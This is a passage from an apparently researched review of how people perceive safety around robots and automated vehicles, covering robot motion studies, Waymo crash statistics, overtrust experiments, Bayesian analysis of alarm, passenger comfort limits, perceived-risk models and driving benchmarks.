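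Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a robot arm. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, 111 people shared a workspace with an arm that either slowed down or sped up to avoid them, at a short or a long distance. People judged the arm more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and rougher when it slowed down. The differences were modest, with the arm averaging about 2.5 when it slowed down and 2.2 when it sped up on a four-point scale from confident to hesitant. Distance had no significant effect on any of the ratings, and neither distance nor the way the arm avoided people affected how demanding they found the task.

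This is awkward for designers, because speed and separation monitoring requires a robot to slow down near people. But Lopez and colleagues did not ask people whether they felt safe. A hesitant arm might worry people who can't tell what it will do next, or reassure them if they take the hesitation for caution.

### Knowing what the robot will do

One explanation for these results is that people want to know that the robot has noticed them and what it is about to do, and they learn little from a robot that slows down at the last moment. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a delivery robot in a mock-up of an apartment corridor. The 42 participants, all company employees, walked toward the robot as it drove at 0.4 m/s. The robot either kept going, slowed down within 1.2 m of them, stopped within 1.2 m, or moved from the middle of the corridor to the side while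 still 8 m away.

People rated the robot safest when it moved aside early, with an average of 5.15 out of 7. Some said in interviews that they felt secure because the robot had evidently recognized them. But the robot also drove 20 cm closer to the wall when it moved aside than it did with the other behaviors, so the extra room may explain part of the higher rating. In the pilot study, people found it uncomfortably close when the robot moved aside at 6 m, and some found it confusing at 10 m. People had no clear favorite at blind corners, where the robot could not react early.

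*Look Further* also mentions a web survey in which people who watched video clips rated a stopping robot as the most polite and most trusted, but stopping did badly in the in-person pilot study. *Walking with Robots* (2026), which analyzes video of robots in transit spaces, suggests why. Unlike someone watching a clip, a person facing a stopped robot has to decide whether to go first. At an airport gate, a cleaning robot halted in front of passengers, who could not tell whether it was giving way. When they started to walk around it, it started moving too, and a mother and child had to hurry to get past.

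Researchers have tried to build this kind of information into the robot's path. Legibility is how early and how surely an observer can infer a robot's goal from its motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from predictability. A predictable motion is what people expect when they already know the goal, while a legible motion helps people who don't know the goal infer it, often by exaggerating the movement. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), the predictable arm moved straight to the block it was going to pick up, while the legible arm first lined up with the block's column.

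Akalin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt safer when a robot that crossed their path moved legibly. But what the motion should reveal may depend on the setting. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway robots whose motion shows either their goal or the side on which they will pass. The researchers expected people to prefer robots that showed the side, especially if the robots also adapted to the person's reactions. This is plausible because someone walking toward a robot in a hallway needs to know which side to take and probably doesn't care where the robot is going.

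### Appearance, familiarity and control

A robot's appearance affects perceived safety even before the robot moves. Rubagotti and colleagues report that people found smaller factory arms less threatening. In their taxonomy, Akalin and colleagues cite a study in which people felt less safe with an android, a robot built to look like a person, than with an obviously mechanical humanoid or a small robot called Keepon. They suggest that the android may have fallen into the "uncanny valley", where a robot that looks almost human repels people.

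Whether people get used to robots is less clear. With factory arms, participants who had done the same task before generally felt safer. The volunteers in the hallway did not become significantly more comfortable over five passes. In *Safe Spot*, some participants said their impression of the robot dog improved after a few trials, while others became less confident because it moved suddenly or inconsistently. Familiarity probably helps only if the robot behaves in a reassuring way.

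Giving people control over the robot seems to help more reliably. Rubagotti and colleagues describe an experiment by Pollak and colleagues in which people worked with a robot arm that either ran the whole task itself or waited for them to start each step. When people started the steps, their heart rates were lower and they felt better able to cope. In the pan example, a robot that waited for the reader to nod might cause fewer flinches without changing its route or speed.

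### An index with a personal exponent

If people differ this much, a designer may want a measure that adjusts to each of them. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, start from an index based on distance and speed and add an exponent, ρ, for the person:

$$b=\frac{s\,v^2}{2A_{\max}},\qquad \text{index}=\min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{d-b-D_{\min}}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}\right\}^{\rho}\right\}$$

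*d* is the distance between the person and the robot, *v* is their closing speed, and *A*<sub>max</sub> is the robot's maximum deceleration, so *v*²/2*A*<sub>max</sub> is the robot's braking distance. The sign *s* in *b* makes this distance positive when they are approaching and negative when they are moving apart. *D*<sub>min</sub> and *D*<sub>max</sub> are the distances at which the situation counts as completely unsafe and completely safe when neither is moving. Pandey and colleagues suggest 0.46 m and 3.7 m, which come from research on how much space people keep from each other. The min and max operations in the formula keep the index between 0 and 1.

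Suppose the robot is 2.0 m away, the closing speed is 0.5 m/s and the robot can brake at 1 m/s². Its braking distance is 0.125 m, and the fraction in the index is

$$\frac{2.0-0.125-0.46}{3.7-0.46}=\frac{1.415}{3.24}\approx 0.44$$

For the same robot movement, the index is 0.44 with ρ = 1, 0.19 for a more cautious person with ρ = 2, and 0.66 for a more tolerant person with ρ = 0.5.

To estimate ρ, Pandey and colleagues staged a medical evacuation with 61 people, mostly psychology and computer science students, with an average age of 20. The 31 "casualties" waited for a robot to fetch them and carry them to an ambulance point along an 11 m route, while the 30 bystanders stood along the way. Everybody took part in six trials, two in each of three driving modes: autonomous at 0.3 m/s, autonomous at 0.75 m/s and, without the participants' knowledge, remote-controlled at 0.5 m/s. After each trial,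 they rated how safe they had felt during different parts of it. After the experiment, the researchers chose the ρ for each person that brought the index closest to that person's ratings of the robot's approach. The robot therefore never adjusted its behavior to anyone's ρ.

A lower exponent ρ means that someone tolerates more closeness. The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders. The robot had to come right up to the casualties to pick them up. They felt less safe than the bystanders, with safety ratings of 3.85 out of 5 against 4.29, but much safer than the index would have predicted at that distance with ρ = 1.

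Pandey and colleagues expected people to feel safer with repetition but concluded that the casualties felt less safe. Between the first and second trials, the casualties' average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83, while the bystanders' stayed at 0.94. But the casualties' own safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11. The paper describes fitting one ρ per person. If so, the index can change between trials only if the measured distance or speed changes, so the fall reflects how the robot moved. The ratings are then better evidence of how the casualties felt, and by that measure repetition made them feel safer.

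The index correlated with people's general safety ratings, at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties, so it captures part of what they felt. Pandey and colleagues also sorted the participants into a few types, which could save a robot from learning every person's ρ from scratch. But two of the four groups of casualties had only three members, so the types may not hold up in a larger sample. The paper also doesn't show whether people felt less safe at 0.75 m/s than at 0.3 m/s, because the ratings for each driving mode are available only on request.

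The index also does not account for whether the robot's arm could reach the reader with the pan. When the robot is level with the chair, 1.2 m away, the closing speed is zero and the index is about 0.23 for ρ = 1 in either case. That may describe the reader's feelings quite well, but a designer would be wrong to use the index as a measure of danger.

### Safe robots and willing volunteers

The people in these experiments were mostly young and willing to meet a robot. The average age was about 25 in the studies by Lopez and colleagues and by Jafari and colleagues, and Jafari and colleagues warn that their volunteers already trusted robots more than most people do. Shiba and colleagues screened out anyone who had had a traumatic experience with a robot. None of these studies tested children. The sessions were also short. The quiz took up to an hour, and the hallway volunteers passed the robot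 five times. Such studies can compare two ways for a robot to move past the same kind of person, but they can't predict how a family will feel after a year with a kitchen robot.

The experiments also used robots that posed little physical danger. A laser scanner would have stopped the robot in the hallway before a collision, an operator watched the delivery robot throughout, and the Perceived Danger study kept the difference between fast and slow small to protect its participants. Such precautions were ethically necessary. The experiments show which safe movements people dislike or fear, but because the real danger was always close to zero, they can't show whether people feel less safe around robots that are more likely to hurt them.

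Virtual reality would let researchers vary the danger without hurting anyone, if people felt as safe in it as they do in person. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), ten people encountered a large automated factory vehicle both in virtual reality and in person. They felt slightly less safe in virtual reality, where the vehicle also seemed a little closer and faster, but seven of the ten thought the results would transfer well.

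## When people feel unsafe without danger, or safe despite it

Researchers keep the danger close to zero in experiments with robots, but driverless cars have crashed often enough on public roads to allow a comparison between people's feelings about them and their safety record. In the United States, people's feelings don't seem to match that record.

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. It found that 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who chose "not at all". Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Only 5% had ever ridden in one. Among those who had, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

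### The crash record

The crash figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared human drivers with robotaxis run by Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project.

Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare fairly because, until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, while human drivers don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that 159 met or might have met this standard. Waymo cars with no human driver, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, were involved in 64 of these.

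| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer | 60–75% fewer |
| With injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer | 68–89% fewer |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. One fewer crash would have put it 48% below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there through June 2026 than human drivers would have had.

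The injury figures somewhat overstate Waymo's safety, because 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, and an empty car can injure only people outside it. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers. Empty seats therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference.

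### Why the fear may not be a mistake

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, comes close to concluding that most Americans are afraid of a car that is safer than their own. Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic signals dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. No Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt, but videos showed cars standing at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing.

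The public reaction to the stalled cars is a fairly clear case of worry without injury. The Pew survey is harder to interpret because its question was about comfort, and people may dislike being unable to take the wheel even if they don't expect a crash. A month after Slotkin publicly argued for driverless cars, a Waymo he was riding in stopped behind a construction dumpster. He knew the crash statistics well but still found it hard to stop feeling that the car was broken.

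Pew also asked about driverless cars in general, while the crash record covers one company in four cities. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places Waymo expands to. For instance, none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so someone picturing an icy road in Minnesota can't take reassurance from the record.

Other companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive, and the little they do publish may not help much. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that Tesla made on an earnings call. Even if "notable" covers every crash that a person would report to the police, human drivers at the rate in the IIHS study would average only about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in five.

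People also have some reason to distrust what companies tell them. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling to the curb. Slotkin notes that Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. Someone who remembers that, or the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, may be thinking of those companies when answering a survey about driverless cars.

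Someone who mainly fears being killed cannot yet get a firm answer from the crash record. The Waymo cars in the IIHS study had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they would have had only about 1.1, and cars as deadly as human drivers would have had none about one time in three. Slotkin counts two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, neither of them the Waymo's fault, in more than 220 million miles of driving. The human rate would give about five, but cars as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about one time in seven. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone, but it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which makes a lower death rate likely.

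Cars with a low crash rate can also fail in strange ways. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio, and in June the company recalled its software after several cars entered stretches of highway closed for construction. A passenger could reasonably worry about being in the car when it next makes such a mistake, even if human drivers make other mistakes more often.

The human average isn't the right comparison for everyone either, because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Slotkin blames much of the public's distrust on illusory superiority, the tendency of nearly all drivers to think they are better than average. But a minority of dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most other drivers really are better than average. A sober, attentive driver may therefore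 gain less from switching to a Waymo than the 68% suggests.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are more comfortable with the cars, but they chose to ride, so they may have been comfortable beforehand. Pew's percentages imply that about 2% of adults have ridden and are very comfortable, while nearly 5% are very comfortable without having ridden. If riding changed nobody's mind, very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride. That is plausible, because most people can easily avoid driverless cars. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride to find out how much the ride itself matters.

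If someone in Phoenix turns down a Waymo because they think it crashes more often than human drivers on the same streets, they are probably wrong. The survey does not show how many of the 71% believe this.

### Following a robot that has failed

People can also be too trusting. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) also describes the results.

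A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the hallway filled with artificial smoke and a smoke alarm went off. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

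All of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions, no matter how badly it had performed before. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers may have followed the robot without feeling safe. Someone who is frightened and short of time may follow a robot they doubt, and these volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. The researchers suspect that the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure because they were under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the result may not carry over to calmer settings, such as a quiet kitchen.

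In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found misplaced trust without any emergency. They had 80 students search an outdoor area for cubes with a robot dog, which was either good or bad at finding useful ones. The dog either ignored the students or paid attention to them, by following them and dancing when they found something. Each student then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing the robot's recommended answers. The experimenters warned them that the robot was still learning, and it got five of the nine wrong.

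Students who had worked with an incompetent dog copied more of its wrong answers if it had been attentive, about as many as students whose dog had been good at the search. The difference between attentive and inattentive incompetent dogs was borderline significant for copied answers (p = 0.05) but much clearer in a trust questionnaire. One participant trusted the dog "because it made me feel that I could count on it".

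An attentive robot might keep people's trust even when its mistakes are more dangerous than a wrong puzzle answer. Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully at a worker to keep their trust despite occasional errors. This would be a bad idea if those errors could injure the worker. The delivery robot that moved aside early reassured people partly because they could tell it had noticed them, but a robot can notice someone and still be bad at avoiding them.

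A robot's warmth does not always make up for its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (2025) describes an experiment in which older adults liked a robot that behaved kindly, but trusted it much less after it made a medication error. Perhaps people forgive an attentive robot for missing a cube, but not for giving them the wrong medicine.

That may depend on whether they recognize the error. In an online experiment reported in *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a home robot tell its user to take medicine at 4 p.m., although the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. Some did so even though they suspected a malfunction or thought someone else had changed the schedule. But the participants were imagining themselves as the user and had no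 memory of their own to rely on, so choosing the robot's time was not obviously a mistake.

### Drivers who trust too much

Driver-assistance systems give people more opportunities to trust a machine too much, because the car steers and brakes while the driver has to stay ready to take over. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Waymo's cars need no driver to supervise them, so their low crash rates are little evidence of how safe driver-assistance systems are.

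*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta. The cars checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, but drivers could easily get around the check or misunderstand it. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system where it was unsafe because they were inexperienced or did not know its limits, and so may not have felt they were taking a risk.

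Drivers who are wary of automation are not necessarily alert. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (2026) compared young men's reactions to hazards in manual and automated driving and found that they reacted fastest when driving manually. Men who were more trusting of other people in general expected less of the automation at first, yet they reacted more slowly when it did part of the driving. The paper calls this "wary but complacent". If the pattern holds for other drivers, some of the least attentive could appear cautious on a trust questionnaire.

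### Alarm as evidence of danger

In the frying-pan example, a flinch raised the estimated chance of danger, although most flinches were false alarms. How much alarm reveals depends on how common danger is and how often people are alarmed with and without it. If *D* is danger and *A* is alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(D\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(A\mid D)\,P(D)+P(A\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

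Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people are alarmed in 80% of dangerous episodes and 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 episodes, that gives:

| | People are alarmed | People are calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

About 1.6% of alarming episodes (80 in 5,075) are dangerous, compared with about 0.02% of calm ones.

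Alarm is therefore poor proof of danger. An engineer who labeled every alarming episode as dangerous would be wrong more than 98% of the time, and a robot that learned from those labels would learn mostly from false alarms. But alarm is still useful evidence for choosing which recordings to review. An engineer who reviews 5,075 alarming recordings will find 80 that show something dangerous, compared with about five in the same number picked at random.

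Alarm is stronger evidence of danger when danger is common. If 1 episode in 10 were dangerous, as might happen with an untested prototype, 64% of alarming episodes would be dangerous. The same unease is therefore stronger evidence of danger with a new machine that has no record than with one that has driven millions of miles safely.

In the original example, the chance of danger rises to about 20% if a second person is also alarmed and the two react independently. In practice, both people often react to the same loud motor or sudden movement, so the second person's alarm adds much less evidence. Unease from someone who is uneasy on every ride doesn't help distinguish dangerous rides from safe ones. Much of the discomfort in the Pew survey may be of this kind.

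This assumes that people can see the danger, which they often can't. Suppose that 40 of the 100 dangerous episodes involve hidden hazards, such as the uncut blueberry, and that people are alarmed in only 5% of those, the same rate as in harmless episodes. They are alarmed in 48 of the 60 visible cases but only 2 of the 40 hidden ones. People therefore stay calm in half of the dangerous episodes, and 38 of those 50 involve hidden hazards.

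The next table compares this mixture with other kinds of hazard. As before, danger occurs in 1 episode in 1,000, and people are alarmed in 5% of harmless episodes.

| Hazards | Alarm when there is danger | Chance of danger after alarm | Chance of danger after calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visible | 80% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 40% hidden | 50% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| All hidden | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gentler-looking than harmless behavior | 1% | 0.02% | 0.104% |

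When all the hazards are hidden, the chance of danger is 0.1% whether people are alarmed or calm, so their reactions don't help predict it. In the last row, danger is less likely when people are alarmed. This could happen if a robot handed out choking hazards slowly and gently but did harmless chores fast and noisily. An engineer who reviewed only the recordings that alarmed people would find fewer dangerous episodes than one who reviewed the same number at random.

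A robot's reassuring manner could also lead people to miss danger without making their remaining alarm a less reliable sign of it. Suppose a friendly robot cuts alarm to a quarter of its original level, so that people are alarmed in 20% of dangerous episodes and 1.25% of harmless ones. Of the episodes that alarm people, 1.6% are still dangerous, but people now stay calm in 80 of the 100 dangerous episodes instead of 20. An engineer who checked only how often alarming episodes were dangerous would not notice the change. Manor and colleagues measured trust in a robot's answers rather than fear of its movements, so it is unclear whether attentive robots have this effect.

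## Passenger comfort in automated vehicles

Passengers who call a ride uncomfortable may mean that the car jolted them, made them sick or frightened them. Engineers use "comfort" to cover all three, but only fear concerns perceived safety. A designer who wants to turn passengers' complaints into a cost function has to know which problem they meant.

### Jolts, sickness and fear

Jolts come from short events such as braking, pulling away, changing lanes and taking curves, while motion sickness builds up during a long ride with slow, repeated movements. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) note that motion sickness can cause tiredness and make people worse at mental tasks, as well as causing nausea. They add that years of fast vibration can cause chronic lower back pain. This pain begins as discomfort but counts under physical safety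 because it is damage to health.

A car can cause any of these problems without the others. A passenger who reads on a winding road may get sick however smoothly the car takes the bends. A car that smoothly closes to within a few metres of a truck on the motorway jolts nobody but frightens anyone who is looking. Hard braking for a child throws passengers against their seat belts, yet they may trust the car more afterwards because it detected the child.

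In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of people's discomfort came from fear. They put 32 people in a driving simulator that reproduced a real car's recorded movements. The car took a wide bend and then braked for a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. A pedestrian crossed at the sign in half of the rides. Throughout each ride, participants turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10.

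The pedestrian made no significant difference to people's lowest ratings with the calm style, but doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style. The car accelerated and braked exactly the same way whether or not the pedestrian was there, so the extra discomfort came from what people saw. They were probably thinking about what would happen if the car failed to stop.

Expectations may even change how people feel the motion. Before the last four rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant then found the dynamic ride more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was identical.

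### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Most published comfort limits concern jolts. De Winkel and colleagues cite several, and they differ widely:

| Basis of the figure | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of comfort in public transport (1976): probably acceptable | 1.08–1.47, forward or backward | no more than 2.94 |
| Swedish trains (2000): half of passengers report discomfort | 1.18, sideways | 0.6, sideways |
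| Standard for adaptive cruise control (2009): allowed when braking | 3.5–5, depending on speed | 2.5–5, depending on speed |
| Study of everyday driving (2017): 99th percentile | 2.85 | 2.6 |

The highest jerk figure is about eight times the lowest. This is partly because the train figures are based on how passengers said they felt, while the everyday driving figures only describe what drivers do. The cruise-control standard gives no evidence for its numbers.

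Comfort thresholds also depend on how researchers filter the data. They calculate jerk from changes in measured acceleration, which magnifies sensor noise, so they smooth the signal first. When the Swedish study used a different filter, its acceleration threshold fell to 0.52 m/s² and its jerk threshold rose to 1.18 m/s³. De Winkel and colleagues suspect that smoothing also removed some uncomfortable jolts from the everyday driving data.

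Their own experiment tested jerks of up to 15 m/s³. They had 23 university staff and students sit in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and rate the discomfort of 136 short pushes forward, backward, left and right. An average push counted as 100, so one that felt twice as uncomfortable would be rated 200. Afterwards, each participant said which numbers they would call "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on, so the researchers could compare people who used the numbers differently. Because participants could not see any traffic, their ratings reflected the motion alone.

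Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, as the researchers expected. But people found pushes with higher jerk *more* comfortable. This is less strange than it sounds, because a push that reaches the same acceleration with a higher jerk is over sooner. If the acceleration rises and falls as a sine wave with peak acceleration *A* and peak jerk *J*, the whole movement lasts

$$T=\frac{2\pi A}{J}$$

With a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s², raising the peak jerk from 8 to 15 m/s³ shortens the movement from 0.86 to 0.46 seconds. People may mind a long push more than a sharp one. If so, a limit on jerk alone could make a ride less comfortable by making each push last longer. But the experiment only tested accelerations up to 2 m/s², so the result may not hold for emergency braking.

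Designers who want programmable limits often use the Occupant's Preference Metric, which Bae and colleagues proposed in *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (2020). It sets the highest acceptable value for five quantities: forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, forward or backward jerk, and sideways jerk. The original system treated these limits as soft constraints when it planned the car's path.

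*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes several profiles of the metric, which have different origins. The strictest uses data from public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance. The "normal" profile uses thresholds for seated people, and the "aggressive" one uses the extremes of observed human driving. Only the normal profile is therefore mainly about the comfort of seated car passengers. The strictest profile also protects physical safety, because a standing bus passenger who falls may break a wrist. The aggressive profile shows how some people drive, which their passengers may strongly dislike.

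### Predicting when people feel at risk

Acceleration limits cannot account for the fear that the pedestrian caused in the simulator, so researchers have built models of perceived risk that also use the position and speed of other road users.

He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, assume that people feel at risk when a collision would be hard to avoid. Their model is called PCAD, for potential collision avoidance difficulty. It finds the smallest change in the car's velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take it off a collision course. It then gives this change more weight at higher speeds, because a faster crash is worse. In simplified notation, the perceived risk is

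$$R=\Delta v_{\min}\left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where Δ*v*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest sufficient change in velocity, *v* is the car's speed, *v*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference such as the speed limit, and α sets how much speed matters.

For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s comes up behind a truck travelling at 15 m/s and has to move 2 m sideways to clear it. At a distance of 30 m, it has 3 seconds and needs a sideways speed of about 0.67 m/s. At 10 m, it has 1 second and needs about 2 m/s, so the difficulty triples although the car is no faster. Slowing to the truck's speed would take a change of 10 m/s at either distance, so steering, which needs a smaller change, sets the value of Δ*v*<sub>min</sub>.

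PCAD also allows for uncertainty about whether the truck will brake suddenly and whether the car will hold its line exactly. It therefore assigns some risk to following closely at a constant speed, which time to collision does not. In a simulator experiment with 18 kinds of motorway merge, PCAD accounted for about 90% of the variation in average risk ratings, compared with 58% when the uncertainty was left out. People seem to respond to what another driver might do as well as to what that driver is doing.

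The model predicts average ratings much better than individual ones, for which its typical error was about 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. He and colleagues also could not check its moment-to-moment predictions. Participants had a pressure sensor for reporting risk continuously, but they pressed it in a fixed pattern regardless of what was happening on the road.

He and colleagues suggest that automated cars could use PCAD as a cost function or a constraint. Such a car would probably leave larger gaps and brake earlier, which would often make it physically safer too. But the formula contains only positions and movements, so it would wrongly assign the same risk to a car with good brakes and a car with failing ones, as most passengers probably would.

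In a later study, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 2,164 people watched short video clips of 105 simulated motorway events and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. From these ratings, the researchers estimated how the risk people felt rose and fell within each event. They assumed that it rises around a maneuver and fades more slowly, a pattern taken from a separate simulator study in which people had reported risk continuously. When they tested the method on nine events from that study, its estimates differed from the continuous reports by about 0.3 points out of 10.

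Two clips had similar peak perceived risk but very different averages. In the clip where the car followed another closely throughout, perceived risk peaked at 5.4 and also averaged 5.4. In the clip where the car in front braked, it peaked at 5.1 but averaged only 2.8. If raters give each clip one label for its worst moment, a learning system will treat the two almost alike, although passengers in the first car would be uneasy for much longer. A designer has to choose whether to penalize the peak or the total.

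The study also trained a neural network to predict the estimated risk from the vehicles' motion. While risk was rising, the network relied more on signs of conflict, such as how hard the car would have to brake. While risk was falling, it relied more on the size of the gap and on speed. This may reflect what people pay attention to, but it is direct evidence only about the network. The raters also watched videos at home, so their ratings don't reflect how braking or other motion feels. De Winkel's participants kept their eyes closed, so the comfort ratings from that study have a different limitation, which is that they don't reflect traffic.

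### Calm faces and an unused stop button

If a car could detect its passengers' fear, it would not need a formula to estimate it. Van Elburg and colleagues tested whether a camera could do this. They filmed participants' faces and used software to classify their expressions during the most uncomfortable ride, the dynamic one with the pedestrian. The software found no reaction in 15 of the 24 people with usable footage. It classified eight of the other nine as happy at some point and only four as surprised, and it never found fear to be the dominant expression.

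The software's known tendency to mistake fear for sadness or surprise does not explain the result. The researchers compared the videos with the comfort ratings and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. People had neutral faces or were smiling when they turned the knob toward "uncomfortable."

The simulator also had an emergency stop button, which all the participants knew about. None of them pressed it or said they had felt a need to, though they were in a simulator and many enjoyed the ride. A car that learned from facial expressions and stop buttons would have recorded most of these rides as fine.

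Skin conductance and the car's motion were more informative. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the position of the knob from five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of a rating in the middle of the scale, or within two points of a rating at either end.

| Data given to the network | Correct predictions on test data |
|---|---|
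| Skin conductance | 55.5% |
| Acceleration of the car | 62.9% |
| Both | 65.1% |

The car's motion therefore accounted for most of the network's performance, and skin conductance added little. Even the result for motion may be inflated, because there were only two driving styles, with the same accelerations on every ride, so the training data already contained almost identical motion. New roads and maneuvers would be a harder test. People also sweat more when they are carsick or concentrating, so a car could use skin conductance to detect that something was bothering the passenger, but not to decide whether to slow down, take bends more gently or do nothing.

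### Comfort in training and in benchmark scores

Developers compare driving software on standard sets of traffic situations. Two widely used ones are nuPlan and NAVSIM, which both combine safety and comfort in a single score. In the original version of NAVSIM, the score is

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures the car's progress, TTC is 1 if time to collision stays long enough, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfort limits. If the car hits another vehicle or a person and is at fault, NC is 0 and so is the whole score. If it breaks a comfort limit but otherwise drives perfectly, the score is 10/12, or 0.83. nuPlan's score is similar, but it adds a term for keeping to the speed limit and gives comfort a weight of 2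 out of 16.

With these scores, software should always brake as hard as necessary to avoid a crash, since discomfort loses at most a sixth of the points and a crash loses all of them. But the comfort term is pass or fail, so once the car has broken a limit, further jolts don't lower the score. One firm stop that breaks a limit is scored the same as a ride that is rough throughout. The comfort term also measures only how smoothly the car moves. Neither benchmark has a term for motion sickness or fear, although time to collision covers some of the situations that frighten people.

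Developers can also include comfort in the reward used to train the software. Rothenhäusler and colleagues cite Gigaflow, a system that penalizes harsh acceleration and jerk during training. Because this is a soft constraint, the software may jolt passengers to save a few seconds as well as to avoid a crash. Another option is to use rules that rank collision avoidance strictly above comfort.

### What happens when software has no comfort limit

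Rothenhäusler and colleagues studied what driving software learns when neither its reward nor its controls limit discomfort. They used PufferDrive, a simulator that replays road layouts and traffic situations recorded by Waymo. The software learned from rewards for reaching a goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, and its previous choice did not restrict the next. Switching from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 4 m/s² in one step would produce a jerk of 80 m/s³.

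The software avoided collisions by braking suddenly and steering hard at the last second, and it exceeded even the aggressive comfort profile in well over a quarter of its steps. The highest jerk was about 46 times the limit.
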